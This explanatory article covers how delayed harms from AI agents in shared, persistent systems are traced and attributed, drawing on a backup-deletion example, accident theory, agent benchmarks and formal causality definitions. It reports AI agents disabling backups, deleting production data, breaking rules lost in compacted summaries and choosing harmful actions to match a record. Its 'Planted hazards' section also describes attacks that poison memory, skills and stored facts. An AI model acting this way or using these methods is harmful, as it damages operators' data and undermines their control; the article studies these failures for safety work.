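# Attributing delayed harms to AI agents that act in persistent environments

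## What is a delayed harm in a persistent environment?

A delayed harm is damage that an action makes possible but that happens weeks or months later, when some other event interacts with what the action changed. A mechanic who leaves a bolt loose can cause harm in this way, and so can an AI agent. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, running commands, editing files and calling online services. An agent's changes often remain after it has finished. If they later lead to damage, somebody has to work out which actions and agents caused it, and to what degree, a task called attribution.

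### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. The *state* is the condition of the environment at a given moment, including which files exist, what the settings are and which services are running. An *action* is anything the agent does, such as deleting a file or sending a message. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its next action from what it can observe. A *reward* is a number that training assigns to the results, with negative numbers for bad results. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of an agent. An *episode* is the part of a trajectory over which training counts rewards, usually a single attempt at a single task. The *log* is the record that software stores of what agents read, wrote and did, and it may be an incomplete or incorrect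 account of the trajectory.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, distinguishes the episode from the *session*, a continuous period of interaction between a user and an agent. A session can contain several episodes or none, and one episode can span several sessions if the system's state survives the gaps between them. An environment whose state survives from one session or task to the next is a *persistent environment*. An agent that maintains a company's servers works in one, while a chess program that starts each game from a fresh board does not. Agents that run on different models, never exchange messages and are active in different weeks may still share such an environment, connected only by the files and settings that one leaves and another finds.

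A piece of notation makes the difficulty plainer. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training under delayed harm, splits the state at time $t$ into a part $x_t$ that the agent observes and a part $\xi_t$ that the environment keeps and the agent does not see. The agent takes action $a_t$, and $x_t$, $\xi_t$ and $a_t$ together fix the probabilities of what comes next. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* then writes the harm signal at time $t$ as

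$$\tilde{c}_t = g(x_{t-D}, \ldots, x_t,\; a_{t-D}, \ldots, a_t),$$

so that the harm arriving now depends on everything observed and done over the last $D$ steps, and not only on the latest action. On a shared server matters are messier than this. Nobody knows $D$ in advance, and the actions inside the window may belong to different agents in different episodes.

### The backup example

A company keeps its customer records in a database on a storage volume, a block of disk space that an administrator can attach to a server or delete. A scheduled job copies the database every night. Three agents work on the company's systems.

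Someone asks agent A to free disk space. Nightly backups take up much of the disk, so A turns off the backup job. The disk now has room, and A earns a reward of 1 for completing the task. An alert about the missing backup goes to agent C, which is responsible for acting on such alerts, but C does nothing. The old backups expire on their usual schedule. Some weeks later, agent B is told to clean up and deletes the volume that holds the database. No backup remains, so the data are lost. This loss counts as -100 on the same scale as A's reward.

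A's switching-off is the *enabling action*. It took a second, but it left a *latent hazard*, a live database with no backup, that lasted for weeks. The distinction matters in practice because anyone who found the hazard in those weeks could have repaired it without knowing that A had created it. The hazard did no damage by itself, and if nobody had deleted anything, the company would have ended up one unit better off.

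B's deletion is the *trigger*. If the backup had been running, restoring the data would have taken a few hours. The trigger did not have to be a deletion, a mistake, or anything an agent did, since a failed disk would have caused the same harm.

C's part is an *omission*, which is harder to identify as a contribution to the loss because C changed nothing. Many other people and agents also failed to switch the backup on again that month. C differs from them only in having a *duty*, an obligation fixed in advance that we can judge its conduct against. Whether A, B or C strictly *caused* the loss depends on the formal definition of a cause.

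Something very similar happened to human engineers at the software-hosting company GitLab in January 2017. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the daily database backups had been failing because the backup program was a version too old for the database. The system emailed alerts about the errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked a valid signature. Then an engineer who was trying to repair a standby copy began deleting the main database's directory by mistake, and stopped within a second or two, after about 300 gigabytes were gone. The engineers found the backup storage empty. They recovered most of the data from a snapshot that one of them happened to have taken six hours earlier for an unrelated test, but lost changes affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. GitLab had a latent hazard and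 a trigger but no C, since the alerts reached nobody and the company found that nobody had been responsible for testing the backups.

Reports of such accidents often mix up the hazard and the trigger. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that a production company had let an AI agent into a server, where it deleted a finished season of a reality series. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found human error and no AI involvement, while its programme director blamed a failed backup. Both explanations can be true, since human error explains why the footage disappeared and the failed backup explains why the broadcaster could not simply restore it.

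### Succeeding at the task and leaving a hazard

Chen and colleagues define a task as a desired end state together with a criterion for checking that the agent has reached it. A's criterion was free disk space, and it did not cover the backup job. A *task failure* occurs when an agent does not meet the criterion. *Harm* is damage to something people value, whether or not the criterion covers it. An agent that frees no space and changes nothing fails its task without causing harm. A met its criterion but left a hazard, and B, which was told to clean up, may well have met its own criterion too.

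*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, uses "failure" both for an agent missing its objective and for an agent reaching it in a harmful way. This broad usage suits a discussion of governance, where either outcome calls for a remedy. It is less useful for studying delayed harm, where the runs of interest are those that looked successful at the time.

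Such runs are not rare in tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of coding agents built on seven frameworks and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which code passed its tests but contained security faults. Both datasets in the study were chosen for their relevance to security, so the failure rate of about one in six is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary work. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark that checks language models' plans against a simulated world, has a category for plans that reach their goal but omit a step that should follow, such as turning off the oven.

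One remedy is to grade side effects separately from the task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) does this on every run and penalizes any irreversible effect outside the task's scope. A's switching off the backup would probably still pass, because anyone could have switched it back on that day. The loss became irreversible only when B deleted the volume.

### Latent conditions and active failures

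The idea that accidents have a dormant part and a sudden part predates AI agents. Its standard form comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) drew on the inquiries into Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle, the Zeebrugge ferry and the King's Cross fire. He called errors and violations with an immediate bad effect *active failures*, and associated them with people at the controls, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff. *Latent failures* were decisions or actions whose damage lay dormant until they combined with a local trigger, which might be an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system. In the disasters he studied, many such factors had to combine, each necessary but none sufficient alone.

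Reason took his evidence from the nuclear industry. An industry analysis of 180 event reports from 1983 and 1984 identified 387 root causes, and by Reason's count operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance work or management decisions. The figure deserves some caution, since the number of causes an analyst finds upstream depends on how far upstream the analyst looks. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* makes the general point that the assumptions in an accident model shape how the analysis is done, and therefore its results.

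Ten years later, in *Human error*, Reason (2000) used the term latent *conditions* instead of latent failures, and stressed that the decisions behind them need not be mistaken. The article also describes his well-known Swiss cheese model, in which a system's defences are slices with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens only when holes in many slices line up. In the backup example, the nightly copy and the alert are each a slice. A opened a hole in the copy, C left one open in the alert, and B's deletion went through both.

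The latent hazard in the backup example is a latent condition in Reason's sense, but A doesn't fit his scheme well. He expected latent conditions to come mainly from people far from the controls, such as designers, regulators and senior managers, though he also included maintenance staff. A and B are both front-line workers with access to the live system. Agents with the same permissions can create the latent condition or trigger the accident, and one agent can do both in different weeks. Reason also observed in passing that many accidents arise when operators disable a defence in pursuit of goals that seem "sensible or necessary" at the time, which describes A more closely. The operators at Chernobyl had to switch off the emergency core cooling system because the test plan required it, and A disabled a defence because it had been asked to free disk space.

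Reason also argued that nobody can foresee all the local triggers, but someone with access to a system and knowledge of it can find the latent conditions beforehand. Such a person could have found that the production database had no backup, even though nobody could have foreseen that B would delete that volume that week.

### What attribution is for

People have at least three reasons for asking who or what caused a loss, and an answer that serves one can be wrong for another.

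To correct a policy, an engineer who trains agents needs to know how much each action contributed to a later reward or penalty, which is the problem of *credit assignment*. The engineer is interested in an action's average outcome, and a single case matters only as evidence of that average. Suppose switching off a backup gains 1, but there is then a probability $p$ that somebody destroys data the backup would have saved, for a loss of 100. Switching it off is worth $1 - 100p$ on average, which is negative when $p$ exceeds one in a hundred. This average value is the same even for runs in which nobody deletes anything. Yet if training counts only what happens within A's own episode, it includes the gain but never the loss, and will strengthen the habit. Chen and colleagues report a milder form of this problem across the literature, in which a single reward at the end of a task provides less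 information for training as tasks get longer.

The best way to prevent a repeat may be a change by a party that did nothing wrong. Reason thought the important issue after an accident was "not who blundered, but how and why the defences failed". The cloud-hosting company Railway used to delete a volume as soon as its programming interface received a request. After an AI agent deleted a production database that way, the company made such deletions reversible for 48 hours, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes. A similar delay would have saved the data in the backup example if somebody had noticed in time, although the storage platform is neither A, B nor C. GitLab likewise focused on making recovery work, and resolved to make someone responsible for the durability of its data, rather than stopping engineers from running dangerous commands.

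The question of who should be held accountable has a different answer again. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that is asked to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The model's developer, the company that deployed the assistant, the user and even the airline could each have prevented this, so each can blame the others. The white paper proposes that at least one human or legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and that society should agree on baseline practices so that people can tell afterwards who departed from them. On that approach, the people behind A, B and C are accountable, rather than the agents themselves. Whoever deployed C is in the weakest position, because C neglected a plain duty. Whoever deployed A may be able to reply that no rule forbade switching off a backup.

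Accountability and prevention can also conflict. Reason held that safety depends on people reporting their errors and near misses, and that they will do so only where they trust the line between blameless and blameworthy conduct. He cited a finding that about 90% of quality lapses in aircraft maintenance were judged blameless. Shavit and colleagues put more faith in liability, which they see as a way to give someone an incentive to prevent the next harm. Reason's concern still applies to AI agents, even though they have no careers to protect, because the companies that deploy them have a lot to lose and often hold the logs.

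The purpose also affects which events are counted. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study of cases from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann (2025) counts an event as AI harm only if there is a direct link between the AI system's behaviour and the harm. The rule is reasonable for a database that has to keep out weakly supported accusations. Read strictly, though, it would include B's deletion and leave out A's action, which caused harm only through B. Switching off backups to save space could then become common across many companies without adding an incident to the count.

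## How do agents' earlier actions cause later harm in practice?

An action can affect another one weeks later only if something carries its effect forward. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these things persistent carriers. They include code and other files, settings, long-term memory (notes an agent saves for later sessions), skills (stored instructions for a type of task), summaries that replace an earlier conversation, and output that another agent accepts without checking. In the backup example, the carrier is a setting, the disabled job.

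An agent may leave a hazard by accident while doing ordinary work, as A did. An attacker may also plant one by getting an agent to store content that will mislead a later run. Experiments on accidents and attacks measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

### Code and files

Coding agents provide good evidence on accidental hazards because automated tests can check whether the code still works after each change. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung et al., 2026) arranges 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, 97 of them three bugs long. The bugs in each chain are in chronological order, and the developers' original fixes change overlapping files, functions or classes. The researchers checked that the tests passed with those fixes applied. They kept only chains in which a strong model, starting each bug from clean code, could fix more than half the bugs.

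Seven language models then worked through the chains under two main conditions. In the clean condition, the agent started each bug with a repository (a project's full collection of code) that contained the developers' correct fixes for all the earlier bugs. In the inherited condition, it started with the repository as it had left it, whether or not its earlier fixes were correct. Averaged over the models and three ways of managing the text a model can see, the success rate per bug was 58.9% in the clean condition and 36.5% in the inherited one. It was lower in the inherited condition for all 21 combinations of model and method. Letting the agent keep its conversation from the earlier bugs barely helped, raising the success rate to 36.9%.

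The drop appears only after the first bug in a chain, as one would expect if the inherited code is responsible. On the first bug, GPT-5.5 succeeded about equally often in the clean condition (61.2%) and the inherited condition (62.5%). On the third bug, it succeeded 75.9% of the time when starting from clean code and 28.2% when starting from its own code.

Jin and colleagues also estimated how many later failures came from inherited code. In the simplest of the three set-ups, where the agent keeps its full transcript, agents in the inherited condition failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of those cases, or 48%, the same model fixed the same bug when it started from clean code. Luck probably accounts for some of the 318, since an agent that tries to fix a bug twice from identical code may succeed once and fail once. The average fall of 22 points is more reliable, because lucky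 successes and unlucky failures largely cancel out.

Among failures traced to one shared file, an incomplete earlier edit was the cause about nine times as often as an excessive one. In one chain, the developers' fix had changed five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. A test for a later bug then failed even though the agent had made the correct change for that bug. In another chain, the earlier edit was excessive. The agent rewrote three files unrelated to its bug, and all eight tests for a later bug failed.

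An unfixed bug is a task failure and not necessarily a harm. But in 40% of the failures that Jin and colleagues attributed to inherited code, the later edit broke something that had worked, which would affect users in a live product.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, found a smaller effect than in ChainSWE and tied it more specifically to the agents' own code. Their benchmark has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks, and agents attempt each later task twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from the code they wrote themselves for earlier tasks. Over 1,996 pairs of attempts, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when starting from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass. On the first task, where both attempts start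 from identical code, success differed by only 1.8 points and in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Task selection may partly explain why the effect is smaller than in ChainSWE, because ChainSWE's bugs all overlap in code, while about a quarter of the later tasks in this benchmark do not depend on earlier ones.

Agents did worse when building on their own earlier code mainly in runs where that code already failed an earlier test, which were 68% of the total. Where the code passed every earlier test, agents did about as well from their own code as from the developers', scoring an estimated 2.7 points better (95% confidence interval: 0.5 worse to 6.1 better). This is encouraging because running old tests after every change takes little effort.

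Existing tests can miss hazards that an agent leaves in code, though. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that had to make a scheduling library work with a newer version of Python. The developers had defined some missing names once for the whole module, but the agent changed only the lines that the current task exercised. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next. Code that the developers added later relied on the module-wide names, and 8 of 10 tests then failed in code unrelated to the third task.

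### Memory and settings

*When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) studies OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps its memory, standing instructions and tool defaults in text files. It edits these files as it works and reads them again in later sessions, so it may turn a one-time request into a permanent rule. For example, if a user tells it that it doesn't need to check this time, it may stop checking altogether.

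Their Unintended Long-Term State Poisoning Bench (ULSPB) has 350 conversations in English and Chinese. Seventy are routine 24-turn conversations with no attacker. The other 280 add one malicious item to the same conversations, for comparison. After each conversation, a Harm Score grades the changes to the agent's files:

$$\text{HS} = \sum_{f} W_f \cdot \frac{h_A(f) + h_T(f) + h_U(f)}{3}.$$

The sum runs over the changed files. For each file $f$, the three $h$ values, each from 0 to 3, measure how far the edit weakens the need for permission ($h_A$), widens the use of tools ($h_T$) and encourages unsupervised action ($h_U$). The weight $W_f$ is 3 for long-term memory, instructions and tool defaults, 2 for the agent's identity and user profile, and 1 for short-term notes. Suppose A's user approved switching off the backup, and A then wrote in its long-term memory that it may disable scheduled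 jobs without asking. If that note rated 3 for permission, 0 for tools and 2 for unsupervised action, it would score $3 \times 5/3 = 5$.

The attacker-free conversations averaged between 3.90 for Grok 4.20 and 6.66 for MiniMax M2.7, so a typical one changed the files about as much as that single invented note. For each of the four models tested, these conversations scored higher than at least one of the four types of malicious item. Most of the risky edits were to memory, with fewer to the user profile, instructions and tool defaults. Instructions and tool defaults are the agent's own settings, whereas A's backup job belongs to the company's server.

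The name "Harm Score" is somewhat misleading because the score grades edits and does not count any damage that follows from them. It also tends to overstate risk. In a check on 40 edits, it caught 87% of those that most human annotators considered risky, but also flagged many that they considered minor. A language model wrote the original conversations. When Xu and colleagues built 50 more from real users' chats, the scores were lower but still well above zero.

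### Summaries that lose a rule

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's conversation grows too long, the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls) often replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. A summary written to help the agent continue its task may leave out a rule that has not been relevant recently.

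In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule in conversation, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of ordinary work, and finally a request that would break the rule. Across seven models and nine such tasks, no agent broke its rule while the full conversation was visible. After compaction, agents broke it in 30% of runs. The rate varied from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

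Agents seem to break rules because the rules are lost from their summaries. They broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where it survived in the summary, and in 38% of the 315 runs where it did not. These runs include some in which an attacker tried to get the rule deleted, so 38% is not an estimate for accidental loss alone. A direct experiment on GLM-5.1 provides more convincing evidence, since the agent broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary.

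The increase in violations depended heavily on the type of rule. It was 50 points for company rules that a model could not have guessed, such as a spending limit, but only 6 points for actions that models are already trained to refuse, such as revealing a customer's social security number. It's hard to say where a ban on switching off backups would fall. The most similar task in the study is probably disabling audit logs, which showed no increase, but an agent with a full disk has a more innocent reason to switch off backups. Violations also rose from 7% to 28% as Chen cut the summary's limit from 300 words to 15. The harness preserved the system message, which contains standing instructions, so rules placed there survived compaction.

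In these cases, the enabling action is the harness's compaction of the context, and the agent that later breaks the rule may have no sign that the rule existed.

### Output that other agents trust

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 1 of 15 runs (7%) when it worked from its own summary and in 8 of 15 (53%) when it worked from DeepSeek's. The samples are small, but these violations required no attacker, only that the second agent treat the summary as complete.

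Agents may also follow the example of earlier agents whose actions are on record. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) wrote 100 short scenarios in which the record contains three harmful actions and a model must choose the next action from two safe and two harmful options. In one scenario, somebody has been discarding inconvenient survey responses, and an advisor now asks for the raw data. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful option. When the instructions included one more sentence requiring them to act consistently with the strategy in the history, they chose a harmful option in 91% to 98% of scenarios. With the same sentence and a history of safe actions, none of the 17 models tested chose a harmful option more than 8% of the time.

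For those four models, neither the harmful record nor the sentence was enough by itself. Some other models chose harmful options more readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose one in 76% of scenarios under neutral instructions. This fell to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado reordered the options, so part of the effect came from their position in the list.

The extra sentence comes close to an order to misbehave, the histories are invented, and nobody carried out the chosen actions. But an operator could easily write such a sentence for a good reason, such as stopping an agent from changing a project's conventions halfway through.

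### Planted hazards

Two benchmarks measured what happens when an attacker plants the hazard, including in reusable skills. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, built 1,896 test cases. In most of them an agent meets malicious content during one request, and the harm can come only during a later, innocent request. The rest are a direct baseline, in which the harm has to come during the original request. The content is either a dormant instruction, a dormant instruction that needs further details from the user, or a false fact. These are the average success rates of the attacks over seven models:

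| Where the content stays | Dormant instruction | Instruction needing user details | False fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct baseline | 8.8% | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| Conversation | 27.0% | 25.7% | 68.9% |
| Memory | 32.4% | 31.5% | 40.7% |
| Skill | 39.2% | 39.0% | 58.8% |

A model that resists an attack at first may therefore still act on the same content later. False facts worked best, perhaps because they don't require the agent to do anything suspicious. In one case, a user asked the agent to remove a discontinued product, and it deleted the wrong one because the identifier stored for the discontinued product was false.

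A hazard could also remain after an attempt to trigger it failed. When Qwen3.5-Plus had stored a dormant instruction in memory, the attack succeeded in 41.0% of cases at first. Further triggering in new sessions raised the total to 85.6%, with no new malicious content. A language model simulated the tools in the main benchmark. Li and colleagues also tested 150 cases with working tools in isolated workspaces, and the attacks succeeded about 40% of the time on each of two models.

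HarnessSafe covers more carriers. Its 328 cases include memory, skills, stored tool information, session summaries, the output of subagents (helpers to which an agent delegates work) and shared files, though only six cases involve shared files. Across seven harnesses, each paired with one model, attacks succeeded in 1.3% to 13.4% of scored runs. Within Claude Code alone, the rate ranged from 1.3% to 54.3% depending on the model. A success rate therefore applies to a particular pairing of model and harness, and is weak evidence about either one alone.

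Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the attack at a time, using 279 matched cases on one model. The full attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases. Success fell to 0.4% when the source was harmless, 2.5% when the content did not persist, and zero without the later request. Cleaning the carrier before that request reduced success to 1.8%. This cleaning is equivalent to someone switching the backup on again before B deletes the volume.

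### From test results to real frequencies

None of these percentages is the chance that a deployed agent will cause a delayed harm. Write $H$ for the creation of a latent hazard and $T$ for the arrival of a trigger. For harms that need both,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(H)\,P(T \mid H)\,P(\text{harm} \mid H, T).$$

The planted-state benchmarks supply both the malicious content and the later request, so they provide little evidence of how often either occurs. Chen likewise always follows the compaction with a forbidden request. ULSPB provides some information about the first factor, but only for conversations designed for the study, and it does not measure the other two. In the backup example, the last factor is close to 1, so the frequency of harm depends almost entirely on how often agents disable backups and how often somebody then deletes a volume.

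Even comparisons between carriers can mislead. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examined an agent-safety benchmark in which responses from online services carried the malicious content in 84.9% of 9,199 unsafe runs. Because 84.6% of the labelled test cases had put the content in such responses, their high share of unsafe runs doesn't show that they are more dangerous than other carriers. After adjustment, the data showed no clear difference between carriers.

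The coding benchmarks are closer to deployment, since their tasks come from real projects and nobody planted anything. They show that agents working normally can often leave code that makes later work fail. But ChainSWE's bugs were selected to overlap, and in both benchmarks the agent's changes carry over to the next task without human review, which might have caught some of the mistakes.

Incident counts can miss hazards such as disabled backups. To learn how often agents disable them, a company would have to inspect its working servers and count the missing backups.

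## When is an earlier action a cause of a later harm?

People can ask in general how often disabled backups lead to lost data. After a particular loss, they ask whether one agent's action caused it, which philosophers call a question of actual causality. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim that thirty years of heavy smoking caused David's cancer last year. Strong evidence for the general claim does not settle the claim about David, because he might have developed the cancer anyway.

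### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. *Exogenous* variables take their values from outside the model, and a complete set of those values is a *context*. Every other variable is *endogenous*, meaning an equation gives its value in terms of other variables. The definitions below assume that no variable affects itself through a loop, so the context determines the value of every variable.

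The backup example needs five variables, each 0 or 1. Let $A = 1$ if agent A switches off the backup job, $C = 1$ if agent C responds to the alert by switching it on again, and $B = 1$ if agent B deletes the volume. Let $K = 1$ if a usable copy of the data exists at that point, and $L = 1$ if the company loses its data. Then

$$K = \neg A \lor C, \qquad L = B \land \neg K.$$

A copy exists if A left the job on or C restored it, and the company loses data if B deletes the volume when no copy exists. In the actual case, $A = 1$, $C = 0$ and $B = 1$, so $K = 0$ and $L = 1$.

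An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its own equation, and leaves the other equations unchanged. To find what would have happened if A had left the backup on, we set $A = 0$ and solve the equations again. The result is $K = 1$ and $L = 0$, so the data survive.

### The but-for test

Under the simplest test of causation, which is also a standard one in law, an action is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened but for the action. A's action passes this test, as the last calculation shows. B's passes because setting $B = 0$ gives $L = 0$. C's inaction passes too, because setting $C = 1$ gives $K = 1$. Omissions need no special treatment here, since not acting is one of the values a variable can take.

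Many other omissions pass as well. If an accountant at the company also had access to the server, the accountant's failure to switch the backup on is a but-for cause of the loss, with the same place in the equations as C's failure. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causality must involve more than structural equations, and added a theory of defaults. In a later version, developed with Christopher Hitchcock, a counterfactual situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. It would be normal for C to answer an alert that it is responsible for, but not for an accountant to restart a backup job. On this view, C's duty helps determine whether C was a cause, not only whether C was to blame.

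The test also misses some causes. Suppose a second agent, A2, had independently cut off the backup store, where the copies go. A copy now exists only if the job runs and the store is connected:

$$K = (\neg A \lor C) \land \neg A_2.$$

Suppose agent A turned off a backup job and agent A2 disconnected the store where the copies were kept. The data would still have been unprotected if A had left the job on, because there would have been nowhere to put the copies. Leaving the store connected would not have helped either, because there would have been no copies to put there. Neither action is therefore a but-for cause, even though together they left the data unprotected, which makes this a case of *overdetermination*.

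Suppose again that A2 is absent, and that a disk fault destroys the volume a minute before B sends its delete command. Neither the fault nor B's command is a but-for cause of the loss, because B would have destroyed the data if the fault had not, and the fault would have destroyed them even without B. This is *preemption*, in which one event brings about the outcome before another can. A's action and C's inaction are still but-for causes, because a backup would have saved the data in either case.

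### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases, and Halpern's 2015 version is the simplest of three. Let $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ stand for one or more events, such as agents' actions, and $\varphi$ for the outcome. The events are an *actual cause* of the outcome if they meet three conditions:

1. $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
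2. There are alternative values $\vec{x}'$ and a set of other variables $\vec{W}$ such that $\varphi$ would not have happened if $\vec{X}$ had been $\vec{x}'$ while $\vec{W}$ kept the values it actually had.
3. No smaller part of $\vec{X}$ meets the first two conditions.

The set $\vec{W}$, its actual values and the alternative $\vec{x}'$ together form the *witness*. When $\vec{W}$ is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause. The two earlier versions allowed $\vec{W}$ to take values it never had, so they counted some implausible candidates as causes.

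In the variant with A2, changing $A$ or $A_2$ alone never saves the data, whatever else is held fixed, but changing both does. The two actions together are therefore an actual cause, and each is only part of a cause. Switching the job back on would also have saved the data if the store had been connected, so C's inaction and A2's disconnection together form another cause. B's deletion is still a cause by itself.

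The disk fault needs more variables. Let $F = 1$ if the fault occurs, and write $F_H$ for "the fault destroys the data" and $B_H$ for "B's command destroys data that are still intact". Then

$$F_H = F, \qquad B_H = B \land \neg F_H, \qquad L = (F_H \lor B_H) \land \neg K.$$

In the actual case, $F_H = 1$ and $B_H = 0$. If we remove the fault but hold $B_H$ at 0, the data survive, so the fault is an actual cause. Removing B's command does not save the data, whichever variables we hold at their actual values, because the fault still destroys them. B's action is not even part of a cause. Halpern uses the same reasoning for Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle, with Suzy's arriving first. Holding $B_H$ at 0 describes a strange world in which B deletes a healthy volume and nothing happens, but it is justified because B's command in fact destroyed nothing.

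The definition gives sensible answers when agents contribute different amounts to a harm. In Halpern's example, two companies dump 100 kg and 60 kg of a pollutant into a river. The same reasoning applies to two agents that write 100 GB and 60 GB to a disk. If the disk fails at 120 GB, both agents are causes. If it fails at 80 GB, only the agent that wrote 100 GB is a cause. If it fails at 50 GB, neither agent is a cause alone, but the two together are.

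These answers depend on the model as well as the facts. Without $F_H$ and $B_H$, the disk fault and B's deletion would each be part of a joint cause, as A and A2 are. Conversely, an investigator can make A's action a full cause in the A2 variant. Leaving C aside, suppose the model has separate variables for backups failing because of the job alone, the store alone, and both. If we hold the first two at their actual value of 0 and set $A = 0$, all three are false and the data survive. Halpern considers this desirable, since people include such variables only if they care how the outcome came about. But two investigators who agree on every fact can then disagree about the cause, so each should publish the model along with the verdict. Halpern knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one.

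### When agents respond to one another

So far B's behaviour has been independent of A's, but real agents react to what they find. If A had left the backup on, the disk would have stayed full, and somebody might have sent another agent that switched the backup off anyway. Whether A's action made a difference therefore depends on what others would have done if A had acted differently.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, include these reactions in the model. The decision process in the title is a standard description of several agents in one environment. At each step, every agent receives an observation that may show only part of the state. It updates its *information state*, which is whatever it uses to decide, and then acts. To turn this into a structural causal model,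 Triantafyllou and colleagues move all the chance into independent noise variables $U$. For agent $i$ at time $t$,

$$I_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t-1}, A_{i,t-1}, O_{i,t}, U), \qquad A_{i,t} = g(I_{i,t}, U),$$

where $I$ is the information state, $O$ the observation and $A$ the action. Each equation has its own function $g$ and its own noise, and similar equations give the next state and the observations. Once we fix the noise, there is only one possible trajectory. We can then change an action and solve the equations again, with every agent responding to the change.

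Two examples, adapted from stories about an assassin, show why the information matters. Suppose A visits the server every night and switches off the backup job if it is running. On Monday A switches it off, and on Tuesday A finds it off and does nothing. Changing Monday's action alone would not have prevented the loss, because A would have switched the job off on Tuesday. The but-for cause is therefore Monday's action and Tuesday's inaction together. That seems wrong, since A did nothing on Tuesday only because the job was already off. The Halpern–Pearl definition does better because it allows us to hold Tuesday's inaction fixed, so that Monday's action alone counts as the cause.

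In the other example, an agent stores the only backup on server 1 rather than server 2, and a hostile agent sees this and wipes server 1. If we hold the wiping of server 1 fixed and move the backup to server 2, the backup survives. The choice of server is therefore an actual cause of the loss under the Halpern–Pearl definition. But if the agent had chosen server 2, the backup would still have been lost, because the hostile agent would have wiped server 2 instead.

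Triantafyllou and colleagues handle both cases by splitting a but-for cause into two parts. Actions $\vec{X}$ are an actual cause, under a contingency that sets other actions $\vec{W}$ to particular values, if:

1. $\vec{X}$ and $\vec{W}$ together form a minimal but-for cause.
2. For every action in $\vec{X}$, the agent would have had the same information state in the altered run as in the real one.
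3. For every action in $\vec{W}$, the agent would have had a different information state.

Tuesday's inaction is now part of the contingency, because A would have found the job running. In the two-server example, the wiping is a but-for cause by itself, so adding the choice of server violates the minimality condition. In the original backup example, A's action, B's action and C's inaction are all still causes.

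Triantafyllou and colleagues compared the definitions on a team version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for prizes. In games where the two agents made 12 moves in total, the Halpern–Pearl definition usually counted at least two moves as parts of causes when the new standard would make them contingencies. The but-for definition usually did this with at least three. The definitions therefore often disagree, but this doesn't show which is right, because Triantafyllou and colleagues chose the standard. One simple five-round draw had 19 different combinations of a cause, a contingency and alternative moves, so anyone looking for a single cause of a long run's outcome will probably have to choose among many.

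### The cost of finding causes

Finding these causes can take a lot of computation. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, found that an exhaustive search of one ten-round game of Euchre, a card game, could take more than 10 billion simulated steps. Their search skips combinations that cannot affect the answer, and it needed at most 420,000 steps to find each agent's exact degree of responsibility. However, they considered only combinations of up to four actions, and a server that several agents share for weeks will record far more actions than a card game.

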